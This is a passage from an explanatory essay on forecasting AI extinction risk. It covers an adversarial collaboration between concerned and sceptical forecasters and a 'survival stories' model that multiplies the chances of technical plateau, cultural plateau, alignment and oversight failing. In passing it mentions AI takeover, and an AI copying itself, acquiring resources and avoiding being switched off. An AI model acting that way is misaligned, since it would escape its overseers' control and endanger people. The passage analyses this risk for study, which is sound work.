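| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed sharply about how fast it would change the world. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability of 15 percent growth than any sceptic did. Sceptics thought that important jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that companies would be slow to adopt AI. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. The sceptics put most of that risk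 after 2100, which would leave people much longer to prepare.

The answers don't support the idea that the concerned group was worried because it expected fast change. When participants considered how 15 percent growth would affect their forecasts, ten of the 22 raised their estimate of catastrophe, four left it unchanged and eight lowered it, including six of the 11 concerned participants. One participant thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. Another thought it would spread the same new technologies everywhere and perhaps make the whole world easier to disrupt, which is much closer to the argument about strangeness. But participants were mostly judging what fast growth would imply about AI rather than its effects, so these answers can't show that rapid change is harmless.

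The groups also gave history very different weight. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Several concerned participants thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to help much. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter.

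Because of this, people who agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail can still give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent 20 percent chance of failing. If catastrophe requires all three to fail, as sceptics tended to think, its chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If survival requires all three to hold, as the concerned tended to think, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent.

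Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued about which side should have changed its view. One pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because history can't support them. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is too weak. The reply is less convincing because those records are mostly for questions that resolve within two years.

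New evidence may not bring the groups together soon. One of the most useful questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The forecasts can also change when people spend longer on them. After about ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, concerned participants thought such events would make catastrophe much more likely. After about an hour, the median participant thought they would make it less likely.

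### Survival stories

A different approach is to list the ways humanity could survive and estimate how likely each is to fail. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
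3. Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

chance of destruction = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here each f is the chance that one safeguard fails if all the earlier ones have failed. In the table, the middle columns give the chance that each safeguard works:

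| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four safeguards is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. If the moderate optimist changed only the chance that oversight works, from 50 to 90 percent, their estimated chance of destruction would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 percent.

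Cappelen and colleagues think each safeguard faces serious obstacles, such as competition between countries that makes a ban hard to keep. They reject the strong optimist's figures and put the risk of "destruction" at 5 percent or more. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance needs more than a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works to get the risk below 5 percent. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying which safeguard they rely on. But "destruction" here includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years, so it is much broader than the tournament's extinction by 2100.

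The method is also easy to misuse because people may forget to account for the earlier failures. If a ban failed because countries were racing one another, the same race would probably weaken oversight. If the moderate optimist's figure for oversight is lowered from 50 to 30 percent for that reason, the result rises to 8.75 percent. Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be more than four ways to survive, and a fifth would lower the result.

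The argument about strangeness needs a different list, because alignment and oversight guard only against dangerous goals, and this argument doesn't depend on machines having them. Humans could survive in four ways: machine thinking stops growing, it grows but the world changes slowly, the world changes fast but stays within limits people can live with, or people slow the change or repair the damage in time. Assigning these chances of 10, 50, 90 and 90 percent gives a risk of 0.45 percent, while assigning 50 percent to each gives 6.25 percent.

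Forecasters in the surveys and tournaments didn't answer those four questions. The closest question, from the 2023 study, was about AI causing extinction unintentionally. The concerned group's median answer was 3 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.01 percent. Those figures include cases where an AI takes over for some other purpose and kills everyone as a side effect, so they aren't estimates of the danger from change alone.
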